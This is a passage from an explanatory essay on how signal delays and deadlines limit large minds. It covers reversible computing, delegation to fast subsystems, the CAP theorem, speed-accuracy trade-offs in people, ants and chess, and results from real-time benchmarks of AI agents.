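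This limit on size does not apply to rules worked out in advance, because each part of the mind can store a copy of the rule and apply it without waiting for a signal.

### Heat, speed and size

The fourth-power calculation also assumes that large machines can be as dense with computation as small ones. Heat makes this difficult, because a machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. In the simplest model from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a sphere floats in space and cools only by radiating. If it produces *P* watts per cubic metre and can tolerate a temperature *T*, balancing the two gives

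$$\frac{4}{3}\pi R^3 P = 4\pi R^2\sigma T^4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. The post takes 3,600 K as the temperature at which ordinary matter melts.

| Hardware | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
| Processors packed at 100 watts per cubic centimetre | 100 million W | 29 cm |
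| Quantum-dot logic | 62,000 W | 470 m |
| Tissue that runs as hot as a human brain | 14,000 W | 2 km |

These radii are generous because they assume a temperature of 3,600 K. Sandberg's 1999 paper assumes that molecular machinery fails at around 1,000 K, which would make each radius 168 times smaller. Even at 3,600 K, light crosses the largest of these machines in about 13 microseconds, so heat limits their size far more tightly than a one-second deadline does.

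Pumping a coolant through the interior allows a larger machine, but the pipes take up space. At large sizes, the volume left for processors grows only with the square of the radius. In a sphere of quantum-dot logic 1 km in radius and running at full speed, processors would fill less than 1% of the space.

#### Why slower hardware can do more

An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and each erased bit gives off at least a fixed amount of heat. If every step gives off this heat, the number of steps per second can grow only in proportion to the computer's surface area, because the heat must escape through the surface. The maximum computation available for a decision then grows with the cube of the time window, so halving the window cuts that maximum to an eighth.

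*Reversible* hardware keeps enough information to undo each step, so it can avoid most of that heat by running slowly. In Sandberg's blog model, hardware running at a fraction *s* of full speed produces $s^2$ times as much heat. The largest radius therefore grows as $1/s^2$, and the volume as $1/s^6$. Each cubic metre performs fewer steps per second, but the whole machine performs $1/s^5$ times as many. At about 3% of full speed, the radius of the quantum-dot machine rises from 470 metres to 470 km, and its total rate rises about 30 million times.

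A deadline limits this gain because signals take longer to cross the larger machine. Let $R_0$ be the largest radius at full speed. If a decision needs *k* crossings, they fit into the window only if

$$\frac{2kR_0}{cs^2} \le W \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge \sqrt{\frac{2kR_0}{cW}}$$

Since slower machines do more in total, the best speed is the slowest one that still meets the deadline. The table applies this to quantum-dot logic and a decision that needs 100 crossings. Its last column compares steps per second with those of the 470-metre machine at full speed.

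| Usable thinking time | Best speed | Radius | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 100% | 150 m | 0.03× |
| 1 millisecond | 56% | 1.5 km | 18× |
| 0.2 seconds | 4% | 300 km | 10 million× |
| 6.5 seconds | 0.7% | 9,760 km | 60 billion× |

Short windows therefore favour small, fast machines that produce a lot of heat per cubic metre, and long windows favour large, slow ones that produce little. (In this model all the surfaces except that of the smallest machine reach 3,600 K. A machine that has to stay cold would need to run more slowly still, or be smaller.)

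When the window $W$ is shorter than about 0.3 milliseconds, the machine is small enough to run at full speed without overheating, and its total computation grows as $W^4$. In longer windows, the best speed falls as $W^{-1/2}$, so the machine's steps per second grow as $W^{5/2}$ and its total computation grows as $W^{7/2}$. Halving the window therefore reduces the total by a factor of about 11 in this range, compared with 16 for the shorter windows.

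Slow hardware has less of an advantage if the decision also involves a long chain of local calculations, because each calculation takes longer. Suppose the chain takes 0.01 seconds at full speed, and the mind has 0.2 seconds to decide and needs 100 crossings. At 4% of full speed, the chain alone would take 0.25 seconds. The best machine for this decision runs at 7% of full speed and has a radius of 91 km, compared with 300 km without the chain, and performs about a twentieth as many steps per second.

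Sandberg pointed out in 1999 that reversible computers can't avoid heat completely. Correcting an error erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into the same right one. A machine also has to erase information when it deals with an unpredictable outside world. Slowing the hardware doesn't eliminate these losses, so the gains in the table eventually stop.

#### Weight and wiring

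The last radius in the table is the largest Sandberg allows for a solid diamond sphere, because anything larger would crush its own centre. For a decision with 100 crossings, the strength of diamond therefore limits the machine's size in windows longer than 6.5 seconds, unless the builders use a lighter structure or one that doesn't have to bear its own weight. A machine of half the density could have twice the radius and four times the mass.

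The links between processors take up space too. Sandberg sketched a diamond machine called Zeus, with a radius of 9,000 km, in which only 1% of the links are long-distance. If the design stays the same, the volume of these links grows with the fourth power of the radius, while the number of processors grows with the third. In Zeus, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, so Sandberg put the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and filled the interior with links.

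The paper sketches two other machines. Uranos is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. Chronos is a sphere of quark matter, which is far denser than an atom. It is the most speculative of the three machines because nobody knows whether quark matter could store or process information.

| Machine | Radius | Longest crossing | Delay ratio |
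|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km | 0.06 s | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 150 million km | 17 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | 100 km | 0.0007 s | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos has by far the highest delay ratio, because its processing steps are as short as nuclear reactions. But it is also best able to consult all its parts before a deadline. It could complete about 90,000 crossings in one minute and Zeus about 1,000, while Uranos couldn't complete one. The delay ratio shows how much local thinking happens while a message is on its way, but whether the whole machine can decide in time depends on the crossing time.

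Uranos, the swarm, is the better machine for a problem that needs a lot of irreversible computation and can wait for days, because it has an advantage in energy. It could erase about $8 \times 10^{45}$ bits per second, compared with $3 \times 10^{32}$ for Zeus, which radiates very little heat because it runs at 4 K.

### Fast minds and their neighbours

Similar limits apply to a group of minds that have to decide together. In a society of emulated human brains, Hanson expects virtual meetings to work well if the signal delay is shorter than the participants' reaction time. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore have to be within 15 km of one another, because a human reaction time of 0.1 seconds shrinks to 0.1 milliseconds at that speed, and light can travel 15 km and back in that time.

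Emulations can also change their speed temporarily. At 100 times human speed, they could meet others up to 150 km away, but a meeting that feels an hour long would use up 36 seconds of the action window, compared with 3.6 seconds at 1,000 times human speed.

Keith Henson applied similar reasoning to whole cultures in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He imagined uploaded people whose minds run a million times faster than a human brain. If they are willing to wait two subjective seconds for a message and its reply, they can be at most 300 metres apart. Henson estimated that a community of this size could hold about 28 million people, and he expected humanity to break up into many such groups.

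Hanson disagreed in the blog post *Henson On Ems*. He argued that societies shared a culture even when messages took weeks, and that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far they can talk without delay. He expected fast minds to form some groups small enough for easy conversation, but also to have important dealings over longer distances. He also doubted that most could afford such speed.

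To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light seems to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner. A message that takes a quarter of a second to reach the other side of the world would seem to take almost three days. Some people conclude that very fast civilisations would lose interest in anything far away. Hanson likewise expects emulations at 1,000 times human speed to find physical travel so slow that it would strongly discourage them from going into space.

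One objection is that this account confuses latency with bandwidth. A connection that carries a billion bits per second would deliver only 1,000 bits per subjective second to the fast mind, but the mind could compensate by building more connections or keeping nearby copies of information it expects to need. It can't shorten the time a signal takes to cross a given distance, so distance remains a problem mainly when each message depends on the reply to the last.

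Another objection is that a fast mind can be patient. How much it cares about a distant result depends on its goals, how long it expects to live, how far ahead it can plan and how quickly it thinks. A mind that expects to live for a million subjective years may not mind waiting a few of them. It could also pause or slow down until the result arrives. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* adds that a civilisation as a whole can act slowly enough for the outside universe to move at a convenient pace, even if the universe seems frozen to its individual members.

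Waiting for an answer helps only if it arrives before the deadline. When someone on Earth sends a question to the Moon, the reply takes at least about 2.6 seconds to come back. If a decision is due in 2 seconds, a mind on Earth has to make it without that reply, however fast it thinks.

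## How can a mind with long internal delays still act in time?

When a mind doesn't have time to wait for a reply from its far side, a smaller part of it can act alone. That part can respond first and let the rest correct it later, or it can have full authority over certain decisions. The whole mind can also do its thinking before the action window opens. Each method gives up something, such as the use of everything the mind knows or a guarantee that its parts agree.

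### Fast parts and slow parts

The brain needs hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, but people who stumble react much sooner. In the 1999 paper, Sandberg attributes this to the brain's division into modules. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower high-level systems regulate them when necessary. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more levels could be much larger without losing its unity at the top. The highest levels would be very slow, but lower levels would do most of the work.

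The stretch reflex is one of the fastest layers of control in a mammal. When a leg muscle is suddenly stretched, a signal runs to the spinal cord, crosses a single synapse (a junction between nerve cells) and returns to the muscle without first passing through the brain. In *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, More and Donelan (2018) estimated that the time from the stretch to the muscle's peak force is about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 180 in an elephant. They put the overall difference between the smallest and largest mammals at a factor of 17.

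But large animals also move more slowly, which gives them more time to respond. At the speed where animals switch from a trot to a gallop, the reflex takes up about 25% of the time a foot is on the ground in a shrew and 60% in an elephant. So the delay only about doubles relative to movement time.

Nerve signals travel at nearly the same speed in all these animals, so their travel time grows with body size, from about 1 millisecond in a shrew to 70 in an elephant. A signal could cross almost 100 synapses in 70 milliseconds, so a little extra processing in the spinal cord adds relatively little to an elephant's delay. In a shrew, crossing one synapse takes about as long as the trip from the ankle muscle to the spinal cord.

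The largest part of the delay is the time a muscle needs to build up force, and More and Donelan are least sure how this time changes with an animal's size. They had too little data on three smaller parts, so they assumed that each takes the same time in all mammals.

Even this reflex can be too slow. In a sprinting animal of about 200 kg, it takes nearly as long as the foot stays on the ground, so an animal that steps into a hole can't correct the mistake with the same leg. It has to rely on its other legs or on the springiness of its muscles, which resist a disturbance without a signal from the nerves. In *Not so fast* (2018), Simon Fraser University's account of the study, Donelan suggests that small animals depend mainly on this built-in stability and large ones more on prediction.

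A fast, local part of a mind has less information than the whole, so it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the local part responds at once and is wrong 5% of the time, while the centre is always right but responds a second later, and that waiting for the centre does 3 units of harm every time. If a wrong response does 10 units of harm before the centre corrects it, acting at once does 0.5 units of harm on average, so the local part should act first. But if a wrong response is irreversible and does 100 units of harm, the average is 5, so the mind should wait.

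### Correcting on old data

The centre's corrections can also do harm, because they rely on outdated information. Suppose a boat is 10 metres off course, and at each step the pilot moves it sideways by the full error in the latest position report. The table shows the boat's distance from its course when the reports are current, one step old and two steps old. In the last column, the reports are one step old and the pilot corrects only a quarter of the error.

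| Step | Current report | One step old | Two steps old | One step old, quarter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 | 0.2 |

With reports one step old, the boat swings from side to side forever. With reports two steps old, the swings grow, and the pilot would do better to leave the boat 10 metres off course. Smaller corrections make the boat stable again, but it takes longer to return to its course.

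When a controller becomes fast enough to keep up with what it controls, the system becomes stable and often far more useful. Sandberg calls this change a "cybernetic feedback shift". But a controller that falls behind can suddenly become "worse than useless". Only relative speed matters, so nothing changes if the controller and the thing it controls speed up equally.

If the controller corrects continuously, the error *x* follows

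$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

where *k* is the strength of the correction and $\tau$ is the age of the data. The error dies away only if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, and it does so without overshooting only if $k\tau$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. Doubling the delay therefore halves the strongest safe correction.

In *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance*, Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) simulated mammals swinging a leg forward after tripping. In a simplified version with unlimited muscle force, the fastest correction without overshoot took about seven times the delay. In the more detailed model, a 1 kg animal had a delay of 31 milliseconds and needed about 199 milliseconds to reposition its leg. At top speed, the leg's forward swing lasts only about 148 milliseconds, so the correction would not finish in time. Stronger muscles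 would not have helped, because the delay allowed the controller to use only a fraction of the available force.

The factor of seven depends on the type of controller. Still, a window barely longer than the delay may leave enough time to start a correction but not to finish it accurately.

Prediction can make up for some of the delay. A pilot who remembers the corrections already made can subtract them from the old position report and work out where the boat is now. This works as long as nothing else, such as a gust of wind, has moved the boat since the report. More and Donelan note that the human nervous system uses an internal model of the body in a similar way.

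In a layered mind, nearby parts can make strong corrections, but a distant centre should correct gently unless it has a good model of what has happened since the last report it received.

### Handing over the decision

Sometimes a correction from the centre would arrive too late, as when an empire's army reaches a rebellious province after the rebels have dug in. Suppose the rebels need 20 days to dig in, and a message takes 15 days to reach the capital. A governor with local troops can stop them in time, but not after waiting 30 days for permission. Sandberg suggests giving governors the power to respond, and observes that real societies and organisations tend to have faster subsystems at lower levels.

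The governor knows less than the capital about the rest of the empire and may use troops that another province needs more. The governor may also have different aims, and could use the garrison to start a revolt instead of stopping one. Suppose a province has a 4% chance of a revolt each year, and a local garrison would stop three quarters of them. The garrison then lowers the annual risk of losing the province by 3 percentage points. If the chance that the governor uses it to rebel successfully is more than 3% a year, the capital is better off without the garrison.

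Sandberg warns that both sides of this trade-off grow if local events speed up and communication doesn't. The capital has more reason to delegate, and the provinces have more opportunity and incentive to break away. (Settlers in space would pose a similar problem for whoever tried to fix their values before they left.)

Many societies combine delegation with slower control from above. A constitution changes slowly and limits the laws, which in turn limit policies that change faster. This fails if people in the slower layer no longer understand what the faster one is doing. Sandberg suggests this failure may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments.

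### Thinking before the window opens

Rules worked out in advance let a local part of the mind act without waiting for signals from the rest. The whole mind can help write these rules, however slow it is.

In simulations by Mohamed Thangal and colleagues, preplanned commands repositioned a leg about four times as fast as feedback control in the smallest mammals and about twice as fast in the largest. For a 1 kg animal, the time fell from 199 milliseconds to 62. This was a best case, because the commands were based on the exact distance the leg had to move. The controller applied full force in one direction and then the other without using feedback, so it could not have corrected for any further disturbance.

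Sandberg applies the same idea to a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. If the change were neither very slow nor very fast, people might not have time to deliberate carefully, but they could still start "cached" actions planned beforehand.

There can be too many cases to plan for in advance. If a situation has 20 independent yes-or-no features and each combination needs its own response, there are $2^{20}$ cases, or about a million. The table shows how long it would take to prepare for every case at one minute each.

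| Yes-or-no features | Cases | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2,000 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2 million years |

The mind doesn't need a plan for every case if some cases are much more likely than others. Suppose each of the 20 features is present only 10% of the time. There are 1,351 cases with at most three features present, and a plan for each of them covers 87% of situations. If each feature is present half the time, the same plans cover only 0.13%.

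The count also shrinks if the features don't interact. A driver can learn to slow down for rain and to use headlights in the dark without a separate rule for rain in the dark. Twenty features might then need only 20 rules. A trained habit can reduce the number further, because it gives similar responses to similar situations, including ones the agent has never met. But it may give the wrong response if a new situation only looks like a familiar one.

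Preparation cannot cover a feature that nobody thought of. Sandberg gives the example of a financial market's circuit-breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices or volumes cross a set limit. It stops the events its designers described but may miss any others, which can give a false sense of security. A limit that is too sensitive also halts trading when nothing is wrong.

### What parts that don't wait give up

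Reflexes, governors and prepared plans all let one part act before it receives signals from the others. Computer scientists have worked out what a system gives up by doing this, because online services keep copies of the same data in distant places. In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that such a service can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of broken connections all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and it is now called the *CAP theorem*.

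*Consistency* here means that the service responds as if a single computer handled every request, one at a time. *Availability* means that every working computer answers every request it receives. In a *partition*, all messages between two groups of computers are lost.

To prove this, suppose a partition separates two groups of computers, and a user changes a stored value from 0 to 1 in the first group. Another user then asks the second group for the value. The second group has received the same messages it would have without the change, so it can only answer 0 or not answer. It must therefore give up either consistency, by answering 0 when a single computer would have answered 1, or availability, by not answering.

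Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out that this definition of availability has no time limit, so an answer that arrives a week later still counts. For an agent with a deadline, a message that comes too late is no more useful than a lost one. Kleppmann also describes *PACELC*, Daniel Abadi's extension of CAP, which covers ordinary delay. If there is a partition (P), the designer has to choose between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), the designer has to choose between low latency (L) and consistency (C).

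Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, turned the choice into a formula. For two parts that exchange updates, the longest wait for an answer is

$$A = \max(L - C,\; O)$$

Here *L* is the time an update takes to arrive from the other part, including processing and any clock error. *C* is how far one part's copy of the data may lag behind the other's, and *O* is the time a part needs to handle its own earlier events. With more than two parts, the slowest connection determines the wait.

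Suppose a mind has one half on Earth and the other on the Moon, so that *L* is about 1.3 seconds, and *O* is negligible. If the halves must always agree, each has to wait 1.3 seconds before it answers. If an answer is due in 0.5 seconds, they have to accept information that is up to 0.8 seconds out of date. If the connection fails, *L* becomes infinite, and the halves can't keep answering and also guarantee that they agree, which is the CAP theorem.

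Some weaker guarantees require less waiting. One is that all parts agree on a single order of events, even if some learn of an event late. Kleppmann cites a proof that, under this guarantee, the time to read a value plus the time to change it must be at least the network delay. A mind that often reads a shared plan but rarely changes it could therefore make reading instant and let each change take the full delay.

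A still weaker guarantee, *causal consistency*, requires no waiting. It ensures that no part learns of an effect before its cause, so a reply never appears before the question it answers. But it doesn't stop two parts from making incompatible commitments at the same time.

#### Two halves with one budget

Suppose the halves on Earth and the Moon share a budget of 100 units, and either can commit money immediately. Each sometimes faces an emergency that requires 60 units within 1 second, too soon for a message from the other half to arrive.

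When the Earth half has an emergency, it can't know whether the Moon half has one too, so it has to act the same way in both cases. If each half spends whenever it needs to, the mind will sometimes commit 120 units. If each half waits to hear from the other, it will miss its deadline even when the other has no emergency. If only the Earth half may spend without asking, emergencies on the Moon go unmet.

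Which of these rules is best depends on how much harm overspending does. Suppose each half has an emergency 10% of the time, independently of the other, and dealing with an emergency is worth 1 unit. If both halves may spend freely, the expected value is 0.2 minus 1% of the harm from overspending. If only the Earth half may spend, the expected value is 0.1. Free spending is better unless overspending does more than 10 units of harm.

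A 2-second deadline would remove the problem, as long as the connection works and the clocks are synchronized. Each half could mark its request with the time, send it, and wait 1.3 seconds. By then it would have received any earlier request from the other half. Both could then follow the earlier request, or Earth's if the times are the same.

#### Quotas fixed in advance

With the 1-second deadline, the mind can instead divide the budget beforehand and give each half 50 units. Each half can then use its share immediately, and the total can never exceed 100. This works for an emergency that requires 40 units, but if one requires 60, neither half can handle it alone, even when the other half's 50 units are unused. The mind would need a budget of 120 to give each half enough for either emergency.

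Quotas become more wasteful as the number of parts grows. Suppose a mind has 100 parts, each with an independent 10% chance of needing 1 unit. A quota of 1 unit for each part takes 100 units in total. A shared reserve of 20 would be enough 99.9% of the time, but only if the parts had time to coordinate.

The halves can adjust their quotas when nothing is urgent. To transfer 10 units to Earth, the Moon half reduces its quota, then sends a message. The Earth half raises its quota only when the message arrives. This order prevents both halves from spending the same units, though if the message is lost, neither can use them for a while.

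Quotas work because each half can use its own share without knowing how much the other has left. They don't get around the CAP theorem, since neither half can find that out immediately. Kleppmann notes that cash machines are an everyday example of a system that can operate offline. A bank can limit its losses by capping how much each machine pays out while disconnected.

### Is a layered mind still one agent?

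Gilbert and Lynch's definition of consistency suggests a test. A mind acts as one agent in a decision if a single part handling every request in turn could have made the same choices. Two halves that share a budget of 100 units pass if they keep to their quotas, because a single part could have committed the same amounts, but they fail if each commits 60 units, because the total exceeds the budget.

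The test is too strict in some cases. The whole mind may have compared the possible rules, chosen to let each half spend freely, and accepted the risk of occasionally overspending. The two halves are then carrying out one agent's policy, even though neither knows what the other is doing. The test is also too lenient. Two strangers with separate bank accounts would pass it, because their payments can't conflict. To count as one agent, the parts also need common goals or a centre that can change their rules.

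A mind's feeling of being one agent is poor evidence that its parts act together. Sandberg notes that people feel they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. People also still feel unified after losing the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A planet-sized mind might feel just as unified while its parts made incompatible commitments. Sandberg's conjecture that extra levels would preserve unity is therefore more plausible for such a mind's experience than for its urgent decisions.

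The same mind can also act as one agent in some decisions and as several in others, even at the same time. If a decision is due before signals can cross the mind, its parts can at best act as separate agents that follow a shared policy. With more time, they can decide together. For example, an empire whose governors respond to revolts on their own can still decide as a whole whether to replace a governor, provided the order arrives before that governor is strong enough to ignore it.

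## What do experiments show about deciding against the clock?

People, ant colonies and AI systems all tend to make worse choices when they have less time, but how much worse varies greatly. Researchers can measure the difference by giving the same agent the same kind of problem under different time limits.

### People and animals

Psychologists call the general pattern the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. *Evidence-accumulation models* offer an explanation. In one of these, the drift-diffusion model, an agent choosing between two answers keeps a running total of noisy evidence. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate *v*, and the agent responds once it has moved a distance *a* in either direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, then

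$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2av}} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The table compares an easy question, with *v* = 1, and a hard one, with *v* = 0.5.

| Threshold *a* | Easy: errors | Easy: time | Hard: errors | Hard: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s | 38% | 0.24 s |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 s | 27% | 0.92 s |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 s | 12% | 3.05 s |

An agent in a hurry can lower its threshold and accept more errors. Frazier and Yu showed that it may also help to lower the threshold as an uncertain deadline approaches. At any threshold, hard questions take longer than easy ones and still produce more errors, so slow answers can be worse than fast ones even though more time would improve both.

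Ant colonies make a similar trade-off when they look for a new nest. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, found that colonies of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* chose faster and were less discriminating in harsh conditions than in benign ones. The colonies in harsh conditions had found all the available nests before they started to move, so their errors came from misjudging the nests rather than overlooking some.

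These ants accept a nest only when they meet enough nest-mates inside it. This quorum works like the threshold in the model, since waiting for more ants takes longer but makes a few mistaken scouts less likely to commit the whole colony to a poor nest. But Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010) found in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* that colonies could improve both speed and accuracy by gathering information early.

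Chess provides better data because software can score every move. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999. They compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Players had about 3 minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games.

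| | Standard | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were worse than the best available | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of these errors, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz. Cutting the time by a factor of 24 nearly doubled the average loss, which is a large difference between grandmasters but small relative to the cut in time. Grandmasters can evidently use much of their skill within seconds.

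Vidulich and Tsang describe an earlier experiment in which players thought aloud for five minutes about each position. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions, but only 22% of the time in difficult ones, where their final moves were better than their first ideas. Extra thinking therefore helped most in difficult positions, where it was more likely to change the choice.

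A much larger set of games seems to show the opposite. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional players. Among moves by the same player in the same game, they found that slower ones were less likely to be the best available. In games with at least two hours of thinking time, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best one. In blitz, each extra second was associated with a drop of about 1.1 points.

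The two results are compatible, because Vidulich and Tsang compared different time limits, while Sunde and colleagues looked at how long players chose to think within a limit. Players take longer and make more mistakes in positions they find hard, as in the drift-diffusion table. Sunde and colleagues found that the pattern persisted after they adjusted for several measures of difficulty, but they suspect these measures miss some of what makes a position hard for a person. They also found that players with more time left on the clock chose better moves.

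### A fast thread and a slow thread

Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the agent thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running during that time. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road through moving traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, it prepares food with a partner who acts independently.

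Each game advances by one step whenever the agent has generated a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, by default it keeps going in Freeway and Snake and stands idle in Overcooked.

Wen and colleagues compared three designs, using two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

- The *reactive* agent uses V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one action per step.
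- The *planning* agent uses R1, which reasons at length and then produces a series of actions.
- *AgileThinker* runs both models. R1 reasons without interruption in a slow thread. Near the end of each step, V3 looks at the current state of the game and at R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action.

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved.

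| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent loses most of its score when the limit falls from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step. R1 resembles a contract algorithm because its reasoning is little use until it finishes. When the researchers cut it off at 4,000 tokens and forced it to choose, it scored 0.01, far below the simpler V3. AgileThinker brings R1's reasoning closer to an interruptible algorithm, because V3 can use whatever R1 has written so far.

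In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. R1 was still reasoning about a position two steps old, but it had already worked out that the apple was a trap. In AgileThinker, V3 read that reasoning and turned towards a safer apple.

The reactive agent's score fell most as the games got harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, it dropped from 0.89 on the easy levels to 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

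Most of AgileThinker's advantage came from dividing the work between two threads, rather than from using more computation than either model alone. When Wen and colleagues made the threads take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than a single model would, the average score at medium difficulty fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

The planning and reactive agents sometimes outscored AgileThinker. In Snake, the planning agent scored 0.96 against AgileThinker's 0.83 on the slowest clock, and the reactive agent scored 0.48 against its 0.42 on the fastest. With a later DeepSeek model on the hard levels, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 at 4,000 tokens per step, slightly below the reactive agent's 0.42. AgileThinker's fast thread also needs enough time to read the slow thread's notes and act on them. It did poorly with 500 tokens for this, and the best allowance was about 2,000 tokens in two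 of the games and 5,000 in the third.

These games were also slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about six minutes, and even the fastest setting allowed about three minutes per step. AgileThinker still did best in all three games when the researchers ran them on an ordinary clock with six-minute steps.

### The same tasks with the world paused and running

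In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on three clocks to measure how much of an agent's failure comes from time pressure and how much from not knowing what to do. Their benchmark has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closes or reserving a cinema seat before someone else takes it.

- On the *Wall Clock*, the world keeps going for as long as the model actually takes to respond.
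- On the *Paused Clock*, the world stops while the model thinks.
- On the *Token Clock*, each token takes a fixed amount of simulated time, 1/64 of a second in the main tests. A response of 640 tokens therefore takes effect 10 seconds after the observation it was based on, however fast the company's servers are.

The table shows the share of tasks that each of three models completed with low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model.

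| Model and effort | Paused Clock | Token Clock | Wall Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3, low | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3, high | above 60% | 36% | 6% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused while it thought, but 14% under the Wall Clock, when the environment kept running. The 14% comes from the first of three Wall Clock runs, which averaged 13%. Slow servers explain only part of the difference, because the model still completed only 30% under the Token Clock, which excludes server delays.

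More effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested on the Paused Clock, as expected when thinking takes no time. On the Token Clock, it lowered the success of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but raised that of Kimi-K3. Under the stopping rules, the first two models were already thinking past the point where the benefit of another second outweighed the harm of delay. Kimi-K3 apparently was not, though more effort lowered its success on the Wall Clock, where its responses took several seconds. Of the 50 tasks on the Token Clock, Claude Opus 5 completed seven fewer with more effort and Kimi-K3 completed six more, so chance could account for some of either change. The gap between the paused and running worlds is far too large to be explained by chance.

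Tang and colleagues also varied the speed of the Token Clock while keeping reasoning effort low.

| Tokens per simulated second | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi-K3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 22% | 56% |
| 64 | 44% | 24% | 54% |
| 128 | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 62% | 60% | 60% |

Kimi-K3 gained almost nothing when the rate rose from 32 to 64 tokens per second, but gained 34 percentage points when it rose to 128. Not counting its thinking time at all added only 2 more. Doubling the speed can therefore matter a lot at one point and hardly at all at another, even for the same model on the same tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results barely changed over this range. None of the three models got much above 60% with unlimited time, so many failures had nothing to do with speed.

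Responding quickly wasn't enough either. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for live conversation, took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort and completed 15% of tasks on the Wall Clock. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, took about 4 seconds at high effort and completed 43%, the best average of any model. It succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of the tasks, which is the more relevant figure when an agent gets only one chance.

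#### People on the same tasks

Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard, five people per task. They did much better than the models at the games and much worse at the web tasks.

| | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, understanding unfamiliar rules quickly was more useful than reacting quickly. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models had an advantage there because they interpret detailed instructions efficiently. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. However, they were recruited from an online panel and didn't do such tasks for a living, so a practised ticket buyer might do far better than 7.3%.

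#### How the models failed

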